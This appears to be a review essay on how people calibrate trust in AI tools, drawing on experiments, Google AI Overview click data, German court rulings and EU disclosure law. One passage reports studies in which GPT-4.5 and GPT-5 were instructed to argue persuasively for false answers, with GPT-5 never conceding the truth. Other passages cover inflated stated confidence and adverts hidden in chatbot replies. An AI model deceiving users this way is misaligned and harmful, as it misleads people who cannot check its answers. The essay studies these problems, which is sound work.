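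A bank employee has a much harder time learning whether a tool is more accurate than she is. Suppose a loan tool judges 80% of borrowers correctly, she judges 75% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would need the outcomes of about 375 loans to have a 95% chance of seeing the tool judge more of them correctly than she does. Collecting them could take years, so for most of her career she is closer to the position of Logg and colleagues' participants, who had to rely on their general opinion of algorithms and of themselves. She also hears more about the tool's mistakes than its successes, because somebody will probably bring it up when a borrower the tool rated as safe stops paying, but nobody mentions the tool when a loan is repaid on time.

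## Experiments with generative AI

Chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how this affects trust by giving some people an assistant that was wrong every time. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right.

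Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

In experiments 1 and 2, students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned. The 123 students in experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in experiment 2 did not. In experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to learn the right answers or not, and gave some of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. In experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them learned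 the right answers.

| Adviser and final question | Learned the right answers? | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after a half-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: chatbot, on a question people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: chatbot, on a question people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
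| Experiment 3: chatbot, on a question people had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: chatbot, on a question people had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, on a question people had confidently got right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, on a question people had confidently got right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: chatbot, on a question people felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
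| Experiment 4: human, on a question people felt sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who learned the right answers trusted the bad assistant less than the good one, much as McGrath and colleagues' participants adjusted their trust to an assistant's record. People who did not learn the answers did not calibrate their trust significantly. In experiment 2, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. In experiment 3, they followed the bad assistant slightly more often than the good one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

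The 89% in experiment 2 does not show that people are foolish, because they were close to guessing on the final question, the assistant was right about it for roughly half of them, and nobody had told them about its earlier mistakes. Experiment 3 is more worrying because people started with a right answer and were 95% confident in it on average, yet many gave it up after a few minutes of conversation.

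Learning the right answers also had a drawback in experiment 3. Among people whose assistant had been right four times, 67% of those who knew this accepted its wrong answer on the final question, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Knowing its record gave people good reason to trust the assistant, which made them easier to mislead when its behaviour changed.

Trust in the chatbot was high from the start. In the first conversation of experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that experience mostly lowers people's trust in chatbots and seldom raises it. This may be slightly too strong, because when they compared only conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, a good record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%.

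People's reports also did not match their behavior. In experiment 1, 61% of students followed the always-wrong assistant's advice, but they then rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. They also could not tell whether the assistant was making honest mistakes or someone had instructed it to mislead them, and rated both explanations about equally likely.

The participants earned nothing extra for right answers and had only five short conversations. Ordinary chatbots are also not always wrong. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when people can't see errors than of how often chatbots mislead them.

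### What people already know

People sometimes reject a false answer because they know better. Across the four experiments, when people were 50% confident in their own answer, chatbots were about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. When people were 90% confident, chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive for true answers. This difference appeared only in conversations, not with one-line hints, which gave people no argument to find a flaw in.

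When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were still wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so the error rate is probably lower for everyday questions.

Noticing a false answer also did not make people warier of the assistant. In experiment 3, when people who never learned the right answers disagreed with the assistant on the first four questions, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet on the final question, those whose assistant was always wrong were no more cautious than the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

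People's confidence in themselves also affects whether they ask for advice. Colombatto and colleagues let 200 people ask for an AI-written plan when organising events such as a dinner party, and people did so for 81% of the events. Those who doubted their own planning and those who thought highly of the AI were more likely to ask and copied more of the plan. In a second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive the advice or not, and seeing it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

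Some of that extra confidence may be justified. In the first experiment, people who asked for the AI's plan covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, while those who didn't covered 27%. But people's confidence before the task did not predict whether they included the step that the researchers had deleted from each AI plan.

### Long answers and honest doubts

When users don't know the subject, they have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the models' default answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The probabilities that the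 models assigned to their own answers would have been higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so these probabilities contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

The overestimation may be smaller in daily life. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers would expect too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

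The researchers also varied the length of the explanations, from a single sentence to around 100 words. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at judging the models' answers about it.

Wording can help people judge a model's answers if it reflects the model's own confidence. When an explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", people gave lower estimates of the chance that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's internal probability. These estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did this matching afterwards, so no participant had used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

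The matched wording did not help people answer more questions correctly. They could see that the model was unsure, but they didn't know the right answer either. When people overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside the laboratory, a user can respond to "I am not sure" by looking the answer up.

These three models, GPT-3.5 (2022), Google's PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-4o mini (2024), are old. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers as a percentage. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

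The models' stated confidence was most inflated on hard questions, where users most need a warning, and too low on the easiest ones. A user therefore can't correct for the error by taking nine points off every percentage. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the real chance was under 10%. When it meant within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81%, and the real chance was 92%.

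Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better on this test. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a real chance of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. It may therefore be worthwhile to ask a good reasoning model how sure it is, at least on questions like these.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations could help people spot a model's mistakes or make its wrong answers more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Participants with a high-school education judged whether a model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's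 written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 44% |
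| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. People who saw the argument in favour accepted more answers of both kinds, but those who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement. People who saw no explanation had the highest rate of false trust.

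Arguments for and against look like the best option, since they lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones, but the evidence is weak. The 25 people in each group judged four wrong answers each, so the gap between 54% and 47% is about seven judgements in a hundred, and the main results include no test of whether such gaps could be due to chance. People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards.

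### Sources and passages

A source lets users check a chatbot's answer against something the chatbot did not write. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in March 2026 with 162 Americans, who checked 15 AI-generated statements about three articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the statements were wrong. One, for example, said that a study carried out in Scotland took place in Alberta. One group of participants could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the statement, and a third saw an AI-generated explanation.

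Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but their mistakes were very different, as the acceptance figures below show. These figures are derived from each group's average accuracy and the share of all statements it accepted.

| Aid | Average time per correct judgement | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 91% | about 26% |
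| Three passages | 33 seconds | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 98% | about 60% |

People with the AI explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the statements. Overall accuracy did not reflect the missed errors, because most of the statements were correct. The passages were a good compromise, although people who used them rejected more correct statements. For statements that summarised several parts of an article, the full text seemed to work best, since three paragraphs can leave out something important.

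The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped people more. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a verdict. The analysis also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the aid, so the results apply to people who use an aid when they have one.

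According to Palod and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. They also describe a comparison by Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025), in which several aids reduced overreliance but did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

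### Several answers to one question

A chatbot usually shows one answer, so users don't see that it might have written another. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 students either one or ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. They found no significant differences in trust, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

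The interviews show how people might use such a display. One student said ten similar answers about who invented the light bulb made the model seem reliable. Disagreement among the answers ought to be a warning, and another student said it would lower their trust, but that student also thought the varied answers showed how much the model knew.

Agreement is less informative, because models often repeat their mistakes. One puzzle in the study described three girls: Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest and has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, the only one who can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten answers in the researchers' example started by naming Keira. A student who went with the majority would have been wrong, though reading the reasoning could have shown them that several answers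 contradicted themselves.

### From one answer to the next

People can't test a chatbot on every question, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing a right or wrong answer to another. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgements, but the models' successes and failures often followed a different pattern.

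A person who can answer a hard question can probably answer an easy one too. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, because people learn arithmetic first. Language models do not learn subjects in that order, and they may have difficulty with tasks that people find easy. To check that participants were paying attention, Jones and colleagues asked them how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question that many chatbots got wrong in 2024. In the same experiments, GPT-5 often gave a correct argument about the billiard ball but a height for Mount Everest that was nearly four times too large at that scale.

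Such failures surprise people because they apply to the chatbot what they know about human skill. This can lead to overreliance or underreliance. A user who has seen a chatbot solve a difficult probability problem may not check its arithmetic, while one who first sees it miscount letters may refuse its help with a translation it would have done well.

Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes are costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 can perform worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. A cautious user who has seen a weak model fail gives it very little to do. If she sees a stronger model answer some hard questions, she may give it every question that looks easier, including some that it gets wrong.

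The kind of mistake a chatbot makes also affects how much people trust its next answer. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* read about a chatbot that gave the wrong time for a reservation, one that invented a research article, and one that suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem-solving and teamwork. In each story, the chatbot then apologised and corrected itself. Participants trusted the next answer more after the wrong time than after the invented article or the biased advice. There was no significant difference between the three in how angry they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot.

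This distinction is reasonable. The wrong reservation time came from a time-zone mix-up, which affects only some questions, whereas a chatbot that invents one article may well invent others. But only one story represented each kind of mistake, and the wrong reservation time was the easiest to excuse.

### What changes as models improve

As models improve, high trust is more often justified. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time accepts 40 wrong answers in every hundred, but only two if the chatbot is right 98% of the time. Palod and colleagues make half of their answers wrong because false trust is rare when a model is nearly always right. Their percentages, like those of Steyvers and colleagues, therefore don't measure how often people accept wrong answers from the best models of late 2026.

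The remaining errors may be harder to notice. If the woman checks one answer in ten at random, and 2% are wrong, she will find a mistake about once every 500 questions. She therefore gets little practice in recognising mistakes, and little warning if the chatbot is much less reliable on one subject, such as village bus times. When replies were obvious nonsense, like those that unsettled the novices in Rapp and colleagues' interviews, users could at least tell that something was wrong.

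There is some evidence that newer models give fewer such clues. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to defend a false answer, it admitted the truth in 4.6% of conversations about the questions they later used with GPT-5. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. Both models were told to mislead, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5's accidental errors are harder to spot. To test that, researchers would need to show people equally difficult questions with wrong answers from older and newer models.

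Better models also change which aids are worth using. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time and a general warning makes a user reject one answer in ten at random, she rejects 49 right answers for every wrong one. An aid that singles out doubtful answers becomes more valuable. Checking can still be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and the check is easy. In the earlier example, looking up the last bus was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 1.25%, so it is still worthwhile at 2%.

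## What happens in real products and what disclosure rules require

Records of everyday use show what people do when nobody has set them a task. Unlike experiments, they rarely include whether the output was right, what the user already knew or what the user did with the output. They are therefore better evidence of reliance on a tool than of how well people calibrate their trust in it.

### How often people open the sources behind an AI answer

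In 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, paragraphs written by a language model, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
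| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The 1% figure is slightly uncertain because the researchers repeated each search some weeks later to see whether it produced a summary, so a few people may have seen a different page. They also recorded only the first three sources in each summary. But even if the true figure were 3%, hardly anyone would be opening the cited sources.

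The other differences could arise because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for each search's wording and each person's habits. For the simplest searches in their model, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high with a summary, and the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. For searches that began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were only about 18% higher with a summary, partly because people often stop after such searches anyway.

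A field experiment from early 2026 shows that AI Overviews themselves reduce clicks (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*). The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome and had them install an extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. Searches without any click were 33% more common when the Overview was visible. The researchers report slightly larger effects in a summary for ProMarket.

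Hiding the Overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches or how easily they felt they found information. Participants generally did not work out what the experiment had changed. This could mean that many people pay little attention to which part of the page answers their question, but participants could also have noticed that the Overviews were missing without guessing the study's purpose.

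In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 38% of people aged 65 or over said they ever read AI search summaries, compared with 72% of those under 30. Yet Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that Overviews reduced clicks more among older users. This may be because older people who take part in online studies are unusually comfortable with AI, or because some older people read the summaries without recognising them. Neither study tested the second explanation.

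Overall web traffic figures look less dramatic. PPC Land reports data from early 2026 that suggest some recovery in clicks from search pages. These data don't contradict the experiment, because they cover only desktop computers, which account for about a third of searches, and combine pages with and without Overviews.

### Why a missing click does not show misplaced trust

The share of users who open a cited source does not show how well they tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose 1,000 people each see a different AI answer, 50 of the answers are wrong, and ten people open a cited source, a click rate of 1%. If those ten clicked at random, they would check an average of 0.5 wrong answers in total. If all ten clicked because they correctly suspected an error, they would have discriminated very well, although 40 people would still have missed an error.

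It can be sensible not to click a link when little depends on the answer or the reader already knows it. People also sometimes click to buy something or read more, rather than to check the answer.

Judging trust from these browsing records would require knowing whether each answer was correct, which the studies did not record. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google describes its Overviews as backed by top web results and generally free of the hallucinations that affect other language models, and that independent researchers have not yet fully tested this claim. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy that found Overviews on 84% of the result pages. These Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. An audit like this measures the answers but does not record what readers did with them.

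Hannah Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that AI answers gain credibility simply by appearing inside tools people already trust, such as search engines. In Lee and See's terms, this would be low functional specificity. Bailey's claim is an argument rather than a finding. The browsing data are consistent with it but don't confirm it, since people may stop reading because they trust the AI answer or because they don't care enough to check it.

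### The Munich ruling on false AI Overviews

Court cases provide detail that browsing records lack, because the parties closely examine a particular answer and its sources. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on Overviews about a German publishing house. When someone typed the firm's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The Overview for that search began with "Yes", described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and ended with advice for victims.

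The Overview connected the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made this connection, and the first source cited, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publisher. In the terms used earlier, the claim was both false and unsupported. A reader who opened that source could have noticed the problem in about a minute, but in Pew's data readers opened a source on about one visit in a hundred.

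Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that the summary is based on other people's websites. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can check the summary against those pages and know they need to, because nobody should blindly trust AI-generated information.

The court rejected this defence, finding that the Overview made connections that none of the other websites contained, so it did more than repeat them. The judges accepted that users might be able to check it, and might even know that they should, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. German courts likewise hold newspaper publishers responsible for a front-page headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. An Overview is also complete in itself, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers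 had no particular reason to check. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

Google cannot easily offer summaries to save time and also rely on users to check each one, because a summary saves time only if people can usually accept it without reading the sources. Under the rule set out earlier, users should check when the likely loss outweighs the effort of checking. Someone about to cancel a subscription because of a fraud allegation should therefore open the source, while someone who is idly curious need not. If people believe the allegation, it harms the publisher in either case, which is why the court could hold Google responsible without deciding how careful users should be.

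The ruling is weak evidence about what users know, because the judges left open whether people understand that AI summaries need checking, and the injunction they issued was interim (provisional).

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a different view of the typical user. A perfume company had sued over Overviews and chat answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that a reasonably well-informed and attentive user recognises an Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They thought the many links and the Overview's position above the ordinary results made this clear.

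SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the two decisions need not conflict. The Munich text went well beyond its sources, while the perfume list largely matched the search results. The cases also concerned different branches of law. But readers see the same layout in both cases and can't tell from it whether a paragraph stays close to its sources. As a description of what lay users understand, the Berlin court's confident view is hard to reconcile with the poll in which 45% of Americans thought AI looks up exact answers in a database.

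Other German courts have also had to decide who is responsible for generated text. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm ruling can still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. Court records have gaps too, because a firm may sue if a false summary loses it customers, but people won't sue over smaller harms such as missing the last bus.

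### Generated, ranked and paid recommendations

In the perfume case, Google showed three kinds of content on one page for some searches. Adverts for the original perfumes and for imitations appeared under the heading "Sponsored products". The generated text, with its own list of imitations, was directly below them, and the ordinary ranked results were below that. The Berlin court treated the adverts as separate from the generated text, whose links nobody had paid for. It also noted that the perfume company had not shown that the text favoured Google's advertisers.

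A shopper who reads the word "sponsored" still can't see how the software chose the brands in the paragraph beneath it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also found Google's own adverts on pages with Overviews, in some cases above the Overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results but not on sponsored links. Adverts therefore receive a larger share of the remaining clicks, but this does not show that people mistake them for anything else.

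Chatbots combine the same functions in a conversation. If a shopper asks one to recommend a dough-proving box, the software may search shops' product data, select a few boxes and have the language model write a comparison. The choice of boxes can favour certain sellers, as in any recommender. The comparison can also contain an invented detail, such as a temperature setting that a box doesn't have. The shopper could catch that error by reading the manufacturer's specifications, but couldn't learn from them why that box came first.

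Users may not notice when someone has paid for part of the answer. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built an experimental chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. When OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said it would label them and keep them separate from the answer. A separate, labelled advert is much easier to recognise than a sentence that praises a brand, but the label does not explain how the chatbot chose the other products it mentions.

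### Two field studies that could check people's judgement

A few field studies let researchers compare what users believed or did with how a system behaved. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy nonprofit, published a study of YouTube's controls based on 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of several signals, or none, depending on the volunteer's assigned group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

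Compared with sending no signal, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. In an accompanying survey, about 39% of people who had used YouTube's controls felt that the controls had made no difference. For "Not interested", they were nearly right. The volunteers may have been unusually critical of YouTube, and a video that resembles a rejected one isn't always unwanted. Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 audit found more favourable results for the equivalent option on TikTok, although the option's effect often did not last.

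The best field evidence on a decision-support tool comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what those scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

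The tool influenced the workers, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. This selective reliance in a real workplace is more encouraging than most laboratory results. The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, which could help them recognise an implausible score. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the tool should have displayed. The study could not establish whether the correct score was accurate for the child.

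More recent reports are less reassuring but also less rigorous. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe clinicians who in 2025 unconditionally trusted a tool's predictions about patients, including some that its developers knew were incorrect. The tool could display the most similar earlier patients, which might have helped clinicians spot a poor match. People who had helped build the tool liked this feature, but other users ignored it. The paper also reports that patients and their families consult some of the team's publicly available cancer tools. These are the developers' own observations, without counts, so they show that overreliance happens but not how often.

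### Posts and reviews

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana et al., 2025) analysed about 230,000 unsolicited posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Crowdworkers labelled a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and software used these labels to classify the rest. Trust was modestly more common than distrust, with shifts around major model releases. Personal experience was the most common reason for either.

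The labels cover much more than trust in the sense used here. One example of "trust" is a post by a student who finds physics much easier to learn with a ChatGPT cheat sheet, and one example of "distrust" is a complaint that GPT-4 has become slow. The student's post doesn't show whether the physics on the cheat sheet is correct. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately on the labels, and the researchers dropped posts on which fewer than three of five people chose the same one.

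*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) studied 17,012 English-language reviews of six chatbot apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, from September 2025 to May 2026. The topics with the highest share of negative reviews were adverts (91%), signing in (89%), server failures (83%) and subscription prices (73%). Some of these topics had few reviews, with only 65 about adverts.

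Users see every advert and every failed login, but they can complain about a false answer only if they discover it, so the reviews don't show that false answers bother people less than adverts do. The method was also poor at finding comments about trust. In a sample of reviews that people read and classified, the software's topics matched almost none of those classified as being about trust.

Both sources leave out most lay users. The Reddit communities mainly attract people interested in AI. About half of the app reviews gave five stars and a quarter gave one, which suggests that people with moderate opinions seldom write reviews. Both sources also miss people who stopped using chatbots without commenting, people who believed a wrong answer and never found out, and loan applicants assessed by a decision-support tool, who have no app to review.

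### What EU law requires people to be told

European law sets different duties for different kinds of system. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and their recommenders, and the AI Act covers chatbots, generated content and high-risk decision tools. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the AI Act's timetable. The table shows where the rules stand in December 2026 under that agreement.

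| System or content | What people must be told | Since when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender on an online platform | The main criteria behind its suggestions and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions | February 2024 |
| Advert on an online platform | That it is an advert, who is behind it and the main criteria for showing it to them | February 2024 |
| Chatbot | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
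| Deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | That AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk tool that makes or assists decisions about people, such as credit scoring | That the tool is being used on them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The largest platforms have had to follow the Digital Services Act since August 2023, and must offer at least one version of their recommender that does not use a profile of the user. Small companies are largely exempt. The AI Act does not require disclosure of AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act also requires developers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Under the amended timetable, those with older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Readers can't see the mark unless an app or website displays it.

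The postponement affects the people who know least about the system they face, but other laws give a loan applicant some protection. EU data protection law requires companies to tell people about significant decisions that are fully automated and to give them meaningful information about the logic. Under a revised directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender that rejects an application must say if it based the assessment on automated processing. The applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision, which is more useful to him than a bare notice that AI was involved.

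### Do such notices help?

These duties mostly help people recognise a system, and do little to help them judge how often it is wrong. In the Munich case, Google had labelled the paragraph as an AI overview, and a menu beside it opened further information, but the judges found nothing in the text to suggest that it might be unreliable. A reader could have recognised the paragraph as generative AI without knowing that it had confused two companies.

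There is little evidence that the required notices lead people to check more. The closest test of the chatbot rule is Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which a banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. In Tang and colleagues' study, instead of clicking on the chatbot's advertising disclosure, participants tried to change their advert settings by typing requests to the chatbot. This suggests that people look for such information in the conversation.

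Explanations in terms and conditions probably reach even fewer people. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network, about three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Journalists and regulators can still hold a company to the ranking criteria it publishes, so the disclosure duty may be worthwhile even if viewers never read the criteria.

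A notice could also make calibration worse. If people learn to expect a label on generated content, they may take unlabelled text for human work, including text from companies that ignore the rules.

Researchers could test whether a notice works by adapting Agarwal and Sen's browser extension, which hides Overviews. The adapted version would add a notice to some Overviews, on searches for which researchers had already checked the answers. If the notice works, people who ask about the last bus should open the timetable more often when the Overview gives the wrong time than when it gives the right one.
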